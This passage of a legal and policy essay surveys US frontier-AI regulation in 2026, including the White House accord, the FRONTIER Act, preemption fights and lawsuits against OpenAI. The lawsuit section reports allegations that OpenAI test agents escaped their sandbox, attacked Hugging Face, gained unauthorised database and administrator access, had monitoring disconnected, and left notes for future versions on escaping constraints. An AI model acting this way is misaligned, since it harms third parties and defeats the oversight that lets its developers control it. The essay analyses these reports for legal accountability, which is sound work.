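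These arrangements can let officials examine a model before its public release, which no state law does. But they don't require developers to provide this access, or to delay a release if the results are bad. Developers were reportedly slow to honour a similar promise of access after the Bletchley summit.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier.

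The accord describes four layers of controls and audits. The right-hand column below draws partly on the National Law Review's account of its omissions.

| Layer | What a company should do | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) and prevent unintended hacking | Which capabilities are too dangerous to release |
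| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | What happens if managers overrule the team |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who qualifies, how they test, and whether the public sees the results |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | What the committee must do about a serious problem |

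The gap in the second row is practical, because a company could have the kind of internal team the accord describes and still ignore it. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company had ignored them.

Most of the accord's wording is soft. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. They use "will" for a smaller promise, to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. Their firmest sentence about the controls is a commitment in ordinary English, even if it has no legal force. Near the end, they write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

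The accord is stronger than the Seoul text on outside checks but weaker on withholding unsafe models. A company following the accord must use an outside auditor or evaluator, while the Seoul text makes outside assessors optional. But none of the accord's four layers includes a commitment to set a risk threshold or to withhold a model that exceeds one. An auditor could therefore report that all the controls work as intended on a model that should not have been released.

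The Cato Institute called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The National Law Review defends the accord's structure, arguing that banks and public companies already rely on management controls, internal testing, independent testing and board oversight, and that a duty to have effective controls may stay useful for longer than a statute about how to build a model. Londoño's complaint about secret testing rules also applies to part of the accord, because companies need not publish their auditors' reports.

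A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) argues against the accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security risks and negotiates agreements with companies to reduce them. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The former official writes that a government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The accord also leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

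The accord does badly on these tests. It might be effective if the auditors are good. A board could verify compliance from the auditors' reports, but the public and the government could not, and the accord makes nobody responsible for enforcing it. The comparison with CFIUS is a little unfair to the White House, because CFIUS negotiates with legal authority and Trump had no statute that let him demand an audit. The lack of such a statute is also the best argument for passing one.

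The signatories wrote in the accord that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

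### The Great American AI Act

Congress had been working on an alternative since the spring. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, the draft would bar states from regulating how companies develop models, though states could still regulate how people use them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), both the audit requirement and this ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

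The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, objected to restricting states' power to act. So did 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, who warned that the industry would use the freeze to challenge state measures in court, Broadband Breakfast reported. The White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

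Obernolte and Trahan split up the package. In July, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of it. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) borrows heavily from California and Illinois law. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and has three tiers of developer. The middle tier covers companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would include a company that spends heavily on a dangerous model but sells little. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

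| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | The company chooses its approach to listed subjects | The same, but above minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department |
| Outside checks | None required | A yearly compliance audit, plus continuing assessment for the top tier |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | Not reportable as loss of control | Reportable within 72 hours |
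| False statements | Covers statements about catastrophic risk generally | Covers knowing falsehoods in release reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to halt a model | None | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent |

Like the one in Illinois, the yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own framework. In the assessment for the top tier, a licensed "independent verification organization" must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It must report at least every six months to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the planned response is adequate.

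The verifier can lose its licence if a model it has verified proves inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. This gives it a strong reason to report problems. But the standard it applies is loose, because protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass even if it was quite dangerous. The bill also doesn't clearly require a company to carry out the recommendations, although regulations could make corrections mandatory in some circumstances.

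If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A first order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. These rules come close to a risk-limit duty and cover internal testing, which the EU's rules may not. However, the Secretary must support an order with adequate evidence. If test results were as ambiguous as those from Anthropic's biology tests, the developer could probably proceed.

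Tarn, the hypothetical developer that skipped its promised filter to avoid losing $20 million in sales, would do worse under this bill than under the state laws. If it had spent enough on AI to reach the middle tier, its maximum fine for a single continuing violation would exceed $20 million after three weeks. Rewriting the promise before skipping the filter would also help Tarn less, because the new text would have to meet the federal minimum. The stricter the minimum the Under Secretary chose, the less rewriting would help.

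### Section 9(b) and the gaps beneath the ceiling

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors evidently intend this to cover existing laws, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A court might still read "new" to mean that existing laws survive. The June draft's three-year limit is gone, so the ban would be permanent unless Congress changed it.

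States could still apply general laws, protect minors, and regulate how businesses and consumers use AI. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers under the federal act, which would matter if an administration declined to enforce it. A state law that forbade the release of certain dangerous models seems to fall outside the three areas, but a requirement to obtain approval before release falls inside them.

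The ceiling would still cover more models than the federal duties do. Those duties apply only to models above 10²⁶ operations, but Section 9(b) protects developers of AI models of any size. A state that lowered its threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic has proposed, would lose its law and get no federal duty in its place. The Under Secretary could raise the federal threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

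The bill would also leave a gap in timing, because it does not delay preemption but would give developers at least a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. Assessments for the largest companies could come up to a year after the first verifier received its licence. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, wants state laws to stand until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

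The usual argument for a ceiling is the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that this estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a debate on 1 December 2026 that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most.

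These complaints are reasonable about AI law in general, but they have less force against frontier safety laws, because only a few very large companies bear the main duties and the state laws already resemble one another closely. The better argument for a federal law is that a catastrophe would cross state lines. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own bill the White House opposed, accepted this at the debate and said Washington should deal with catastrophic risks. He still opposed freezing state law for three years, which he called a lifetime in AI.

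### A federal floor or a ban

Trahan changed course after the midterm elections. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

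A floor would solve most of the problems with Section 9(b), but someone would have to decide which laws are "more protective". That is easy for a reporting deadline but harder for a state law that covers more models than the federal act and requires less of their developers. Companies would probably take such cases to court.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason. This would be the strictest form of risk-limit duty, in which the state sets the limit and forbids anyone to exceed it. Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. In November Casar named a narrower ban,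 on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek reported that Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

### The new majorities and the veto

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bills the current Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

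The result makes a broad ceiling less likely. Democrats who disliked Section 9(b) no longer need to accept it to win the support of a Republican House majority, and Trahan's rewrite suggests that they won't. Hearings on the companies' safety incidents are also more likely, since Democrats will control the committees and have said that incident disclosure is on their agenda. But they have not agreed on how to organise the work. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

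To pass a federal duty, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster under current Senate rules. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans would be willing. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, for example, is one of three leaders of a new House caucus on AI safety. But the caucus began with only a little over two dozen members from both parties.

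Trump might sign a federal AI safety bill. He has already signed a document that raises the possibility of codifying audits, and the companies that also signed it would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring what they say they are committed to doing. A bill limited to the four layers would have the best chance, though it would not specify when a company must stop. The harder dispute is over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Trump has spent a year trying to curb those laws, so he would gain little from a federal minimum that states could exceed, and most Democrats have little reason to give him a law that stops states from going further.

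If that deadlock lasts until his term ends in January 2029, the state laws will stand unless a court strikes them down. Other states may pass similar laws, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.

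## Enforcing safety promises through general law

California has an AI safety statute, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to companies of every kind. General laws like these can give a voluntary safety promise legal force. A company that says it follows its safety framework but doesn't may have deceived its customers. If its carelessness injures someone, a court may use the framework as evidence of what reasonable care required. Investors can also sue over false statements about safety, and Anthropic took on a new form of this risk when it listed its shares in November.

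### The allegations against OpenAI

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI was testing experimental models without the safeguards it puts on released ones. In the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that they had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

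There had been other warnings. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from state attorneys general, cites reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected.

The complaint also says that OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

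OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

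One reason to use general law is that SB 53 barely applied to the incident. It did not even require OpenAI to report the hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### Safety statements as deception

Bonta's first claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. In the complaint, he objects to OpenAI's assurances that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experimental tests. He also says the company was misleading when it stated that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure "sandboxes", isolated environments that the models could not break out of.

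The complaint comes closest to enforcing a safety framework when it alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its summary of the case does not name the Preparedness Framework, and its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. The state needs neither the framework nor SB 53 for a deception claim, because an assurance in a blog post can mislead people as well as one in a formal framework can.

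NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. That admission is useful to the state, but "robust" is a matter of degree, and OpenAI could argue that imperfect monitoring doesn't make the word false. A claim of constant oversight is easier to disprove because any lapse would contradict it.

The state wants the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to each pay $2,500 per violation. Together they would owe $400,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, and up to $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled Californians. Courts have sometimes counted violations broadly. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, much of it calculated from the number of marketing materials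 in circulation.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition and to give up the profits from any misconduct (disgorgement). The injunction he seeks could matter more than the money because it would give one company a binding duty to follow safety procedures. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), it would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

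### The Federal Trade Commission and the accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring deception cases nationwide. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out the commission's three-part test. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, it must be judged from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably, and it must be material to that consumer's decision.

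The argument that general law covers voluntary AI pledges dates from July 2023, four days after the White House announced the first set. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) points out that the FTC can act when a company breaks a public promise, including a promise to follow voluntary principles. The commission had already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data. The article concedes that the AI pledges left "wiggle room", but notes that the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary person.

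The same reasoning applies better to some parts of the White House accord than to others. If a signatory falsely announced that an outside auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could probably act. The FTC would have a harder time enforcing the accord's own statements about what companies "should" do. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. An audit of the developer might well matter to a bank choosing a model to run its software, but it might not matter to someone using a chatbot to plan dinners.

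An FTC case over a broken promise usually leads to an order before it costs the company much. The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under its basic statute, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 over privacy assurances to users of Apple's Safari browser because it was already under such an order. A first case against an AI company would therefore matter mainly because the order would impose obligations that the company could not revise on its own.

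On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The companies had signed the accord the day before, but the New York Post reported that the investigation had been under way for months, so it can't have been prompted by a breach of the accord. The commission has not said whether it has found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

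The FTC's willingness to enforce is uncertain. In December 2025 its two commissioners voted to set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that they cited a conflict with the White House's AI Action Plan. Chairman Andrew Ferguson had dissented from the original order. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that Ferguson believed calling a practice unfair requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid.

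Deception cases fit the current commission's approach better. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false claims about them. Ferguson is also a vice chair of a White House task force on how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He and Trump have emphasised strict enforcement of existing law against bad conduct. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, went further in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), calling self-regulation by big technology companies a "proven failure" and asking Congress to act.

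### Nuisance, negligence and reasonable care

Deception law fits the Hugging Face attack poorly because the attack's main victim was not a misled customer. California's second claim, public nuisance, avoids this problem and does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything. A public nuisance is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

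Safety statements can still serve as evidence, because they show what a company knew. The complaint stresses that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Knowledge also mattered in California's long case over lead paint. In 2017, an appeals court held three manufacturers liable for promoting the paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million.

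Other courts have been less willing to extend nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the manufacture, marketing and sale of products. A California court need not follow that ruling, and OpenAI's position is different because the alleged harm came from experiments it was running itself. That is closer to a factory leaking fumes than to a shop selling a dangerous medicine.

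In a negligence case, an injured person must show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the injury. California's suit includes no separate negligence claim. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly over harm from ChatGPT, and that suit includes claims of negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026).

A company's published safety framework can be evidence of what it thought care required, although breaking one of its rules isn't automatically negligent. Industry-wide practice can also be evidence, as Wildeford pointed out, so if most developers keep experimental agents off the internet, one that doesn't will have to explain why.

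Common practice isn't a complete defence, however. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. For the same reason, a court could reject OpenAI's reply that every major lab faces the same problem. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators have told Congress that many frontier companies monitor test models mainly with other AI systems, or restrain them through written instructions. A court could find these practices common but inadequate.

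A promise can also create a legal duty. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of "negligent undertaking" in a private suit. Under this rule, someone who takes on the job of protecting others must use reasonable care, and may be liable for failing to if the failure increases the danger or others relied on them. The rule might apply to a developer that publicly promises to keep weapons advice from novices.

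Rewriting a safety promise at the last minute would probably protect a developer less under negligence law than under the state AI statutes. Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer, replaces its promised filter with "safeguards that Tarn considers appropriate", and a customer then uses the model in an attack. Under an adherence duty, the new text would probably protect Tarn. In a negligence trial, the victims' lawyers would show the jury the old text as proof that Tarn knew which precaution was needed and dropped it. But negligence law helps only after someone has been hurt. The victims would also have to prove that the model's advice made the attack possible, and Tarn might not have enough money to compensate them.

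### What a listed company tells investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. If the statement contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors can also sue over a later blog post or speech under a separate antifraud rule, but they then have to show that the company lied or was reckless and that they lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce these rules too. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay the agency $200 million over statements about the safety of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, without admitting or denying the agency's findings.

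Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publicly traded long before they published safety frameworks, but frontier models are only one part of their businesses. Anthropic sells little else, so a false statement about its safeguards is more likely to matter to a reasonable investor, particularly now that incidents can lead to lawsuits and delayed model releases.

Damages can be far larger than the fines under state AI laws. Suppose Tarn writes in its registration statement that it releases no model without a tested filter, then sells 10 million shares at $50. Investors later learn that the statement was false, and the price falls to $40. Buyers could claim up to $100 million, five times the sales that Tarn would have lost by waiting for the filter.

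Courts tend to dismiss claims over vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery. A company can also warn investors that it may change its safety policy at any time. But a warning that describes a danger as merely possible can itself mislead if the danger has already materialised. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet on that basis, over a privacy flaw in Google+ that the company had found but not disclosed.

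Investor law protects investors' money, and it would allow a company to take enormous risks with public safety as long as it described them honestly.

### The incentive to promise less

Like an adherence duty, general law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. A dispute in February 2026 shows how vague wording can also help a company defend itself when it is accused of breaking a promise. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company called the relevant language in its Preparedness Framework ambiguous.

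Privacy law has long tested this objection. The FTC has brought hundreds of cases over companies' privacy policies, yet companies still publish them, partly because California has since 2004 required most commercial websites that collect personal data to post one. But the policies became notoriously opaque and complicated, and safety frameworks could become so too under SB 53. The FTC considers the overall impression a statement gives, which limits how much a company gains from obscure wording but doesn't stop it from plainly promising very little.

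The objection is therefore strong against deception law and investor law, which can only hold companies to what they have said. It is much weaker against nuisance and negligence law, since a company that promises nothing can still be liable for careless testing. But judges applying nuisance and negligence law must decide what counts as careless case by case, which may take years.

An injunction could work faster, and Florida has asked for the broadest one so far. According to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026), the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If a judge agreed, OpenAI would face something close to a risk-limit duty, whatever its own framework promised. But a judge may hesitate to impose a restriction that elected lawmakers have declined to enact, and New York dropped its ban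 on releasing high-risk models before its law took effect.

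## Whether international law already obliges states to act

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), by three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues that international law already obliges every state to regulate AI development, because AI might cause human extinction. If this is right, a government that leaves the matter to companies is breaking international law, whatever its own legislature has decided. Lawmakers in California, New York and Washington, by contrast, have treated the regulation of frontier AI as optional.

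A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary law binds all states, and it forms when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. General principles help courts fill gaps and interpret other rules. No treaty specifically requires states to prevent AI from causing human extinction, so Druzin and colleagues build their case from older materials:

- The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law.
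- It applies beyond environmental protection.
- It requires states to act, and does not merely permit them to.
- The right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies, even when the threat is uncertain.
- The possibility that AI will cause human extinction is such a threat.
- States must therefore regulate AI development.

Much of the authority against these steps is in the article's own footnotes.

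### The legal status of precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Small island states had argued for precaution in the climate negotiations. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," Vanuatu's ambassador told the negotiators in 1991, when the evidence that humans were warming the planet was weaker than it is now.

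The declaration is not a treaty and binds nobody by itself, but many environmental treaties have adopted similar wording. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) gave the principle a firmer basis in an advisory opinion on companies that explore the deep seabed under a state's sponsorship. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) held that precaution is part of the sponsoring state's due diligence, its duty to take reasonable measures against harm from activities under its control. A state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" breaches this duty, even if the evidence is still insufficient. The chamber also saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. In 2024 ITLOS told states to apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gases that harm the sea.

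The trend towards precaution has not yet become a rule of international law. In 2006, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. The panel was hearing a dispute over Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, issued a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. Such opinions don't bind states, but according to CAUL OER Collective's *The ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States*, states usually accept them as final. The ICJ agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) that precaution is an integral part of due diligence. But it listed precaution among the principles that guide how other rules are interpreted, separately from the customary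 duties. Foster's *Science and the Precautionary Principle* reads the opinion as embracing the principle "with thoroughness and care". Both descriptions seem accurate to me, since a court can embrace a principle without making it a customary duty.

 The judges used precaution to make an existing duty stricter, without turning it into a separate duty.

That may be enough for the argument about AI. If precaution only sharpens other duties, Druzin and colleagues need another duty to apply it to, and the right to life could supply one.

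### Precaution outside environmental law

Druzin and colleagues point out that the precautionary principle already covers human health as well as nature. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology include it, and a WTO agreement lets states adopt provisional food safety measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. In 2002 an EU court extended the principle to public health and consumer safety. The Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. In 2017 the European Parliament called for safety evaluations of robotics and AI in line with the principle, though its resolution was not law.

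The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, the precautionary principle covers only the environment. In a 1998 dispute over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body considered that the principle had yet to receive "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law.

The most recent authorities don't settle whether states are already obliged to act on AI safety. The International Court of Justice was answering questions about the climate. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, adopted a resolution under which due diligence includes precautionary measures against serious or irreversible harm, but the resolution concerns the environment beyond national borders.

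The health examples show that states have accepted the reasoning behind precaution in other fields. But each rests on a particular treaty or on EU law, so inferring a general rule from them is one of the weakest steps in the argument. States that wanted precaution for chemicals wrote it into a treaty. They may have been spelling out a rule they thought already existed, or they may have believed there would be no rule without the treaty.

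### A duty to act or a permission

Suppose a government bans an AI model until its developer adds safeguards, and a trading partner complains that the science is unsettled. If precaution only justifies action, the government can use it to defend the ban, but if precaution requires action, the government might have broken the law had it done nothing.

The permissive reading has plenty of support. James Crawford, then an ICJ judge, wrote in a 2019 textbook that the principle can imply that regulation is justified while a risk remains uncertain. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a qualified and respected source. On this reading, international law protects a state that regulates AI but doesn't require any state to do so.

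The ITLOS and ICJ opinions support a duty to act on a risk even when the science is uncertain. A state that ignores plausible indications of risk fails in its due diligence, and the ICJ added that states should not delay preventive action because of scientific uncertainty. EU judges similarly held in a 2016 e-cigarette case that the EU legislature had to act once it knew of serious scientific information alleging a potential risk from a fairly new product. A duty to act does not determine which action a state must take. In the 2001 MOX Plant case, which concerned a British nuclear fuel plant, ITLOS held that prudence and caution required Britain and Ireland to exchange information about the risks and devise ways to deal with them, but it did not order Britain to keep the plant closed.

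The strictest version of precaution would reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to carry out a dangerous activity must show that it is safe. Similarly, a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea to report studies showing that dumping would not be hazardous. Druzin and colleagues would place the same burden on AI developers, who know most about their own models. They argue that states should not authorise AI products until the potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, are fully understood.

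They concede that this version lacks sufficient international support. Argentina made a similar argument against Uruguay in the Pulp Mills case, and in 2010 the ICJ replied that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. The proposed standard would also be close to a ban in practice, because no developer fully understands what its models could do.

### The right to life and private companies

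International human rights law directly binds states but not companies. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not law. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on positive obligations, which require a state to protect people from others as well as refrain from harming them itself.

The main source of any existing obligation is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects the right to life. In General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets the article as requiring states to exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. Under this interpretation, a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, explained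 that a state cannot wait until the last minute and must deal with the causes.

The European Court of Human Rights has developed a similar duty for dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it, two years after an expert report warned of the danger. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the authorities failed to protect a town from mudslides despite repeated warnings. The court held in both cases that the state had violated the right to life. It requires states to regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and to compel those responsible to take practical measures to protect people.

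A stricter line of cases starts with *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. The court held that the police would have violated the right to life only if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person. The risk of extinction from AI would fail this test, because nobody can show that it is immediate.

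Druzin and colleagues answer that the test suits cases about police protection of particular people, and that the law has developed a broader duty for threats to society. The rubbish tip and mudslide cases support them, since the court did not ask whether the authorities knew which residents would die. But the authorities in those cases had specific warnings about a well-understood physical danger. Extending the duty to AI would be a considerable step, because experts dispute whether the danger exists.

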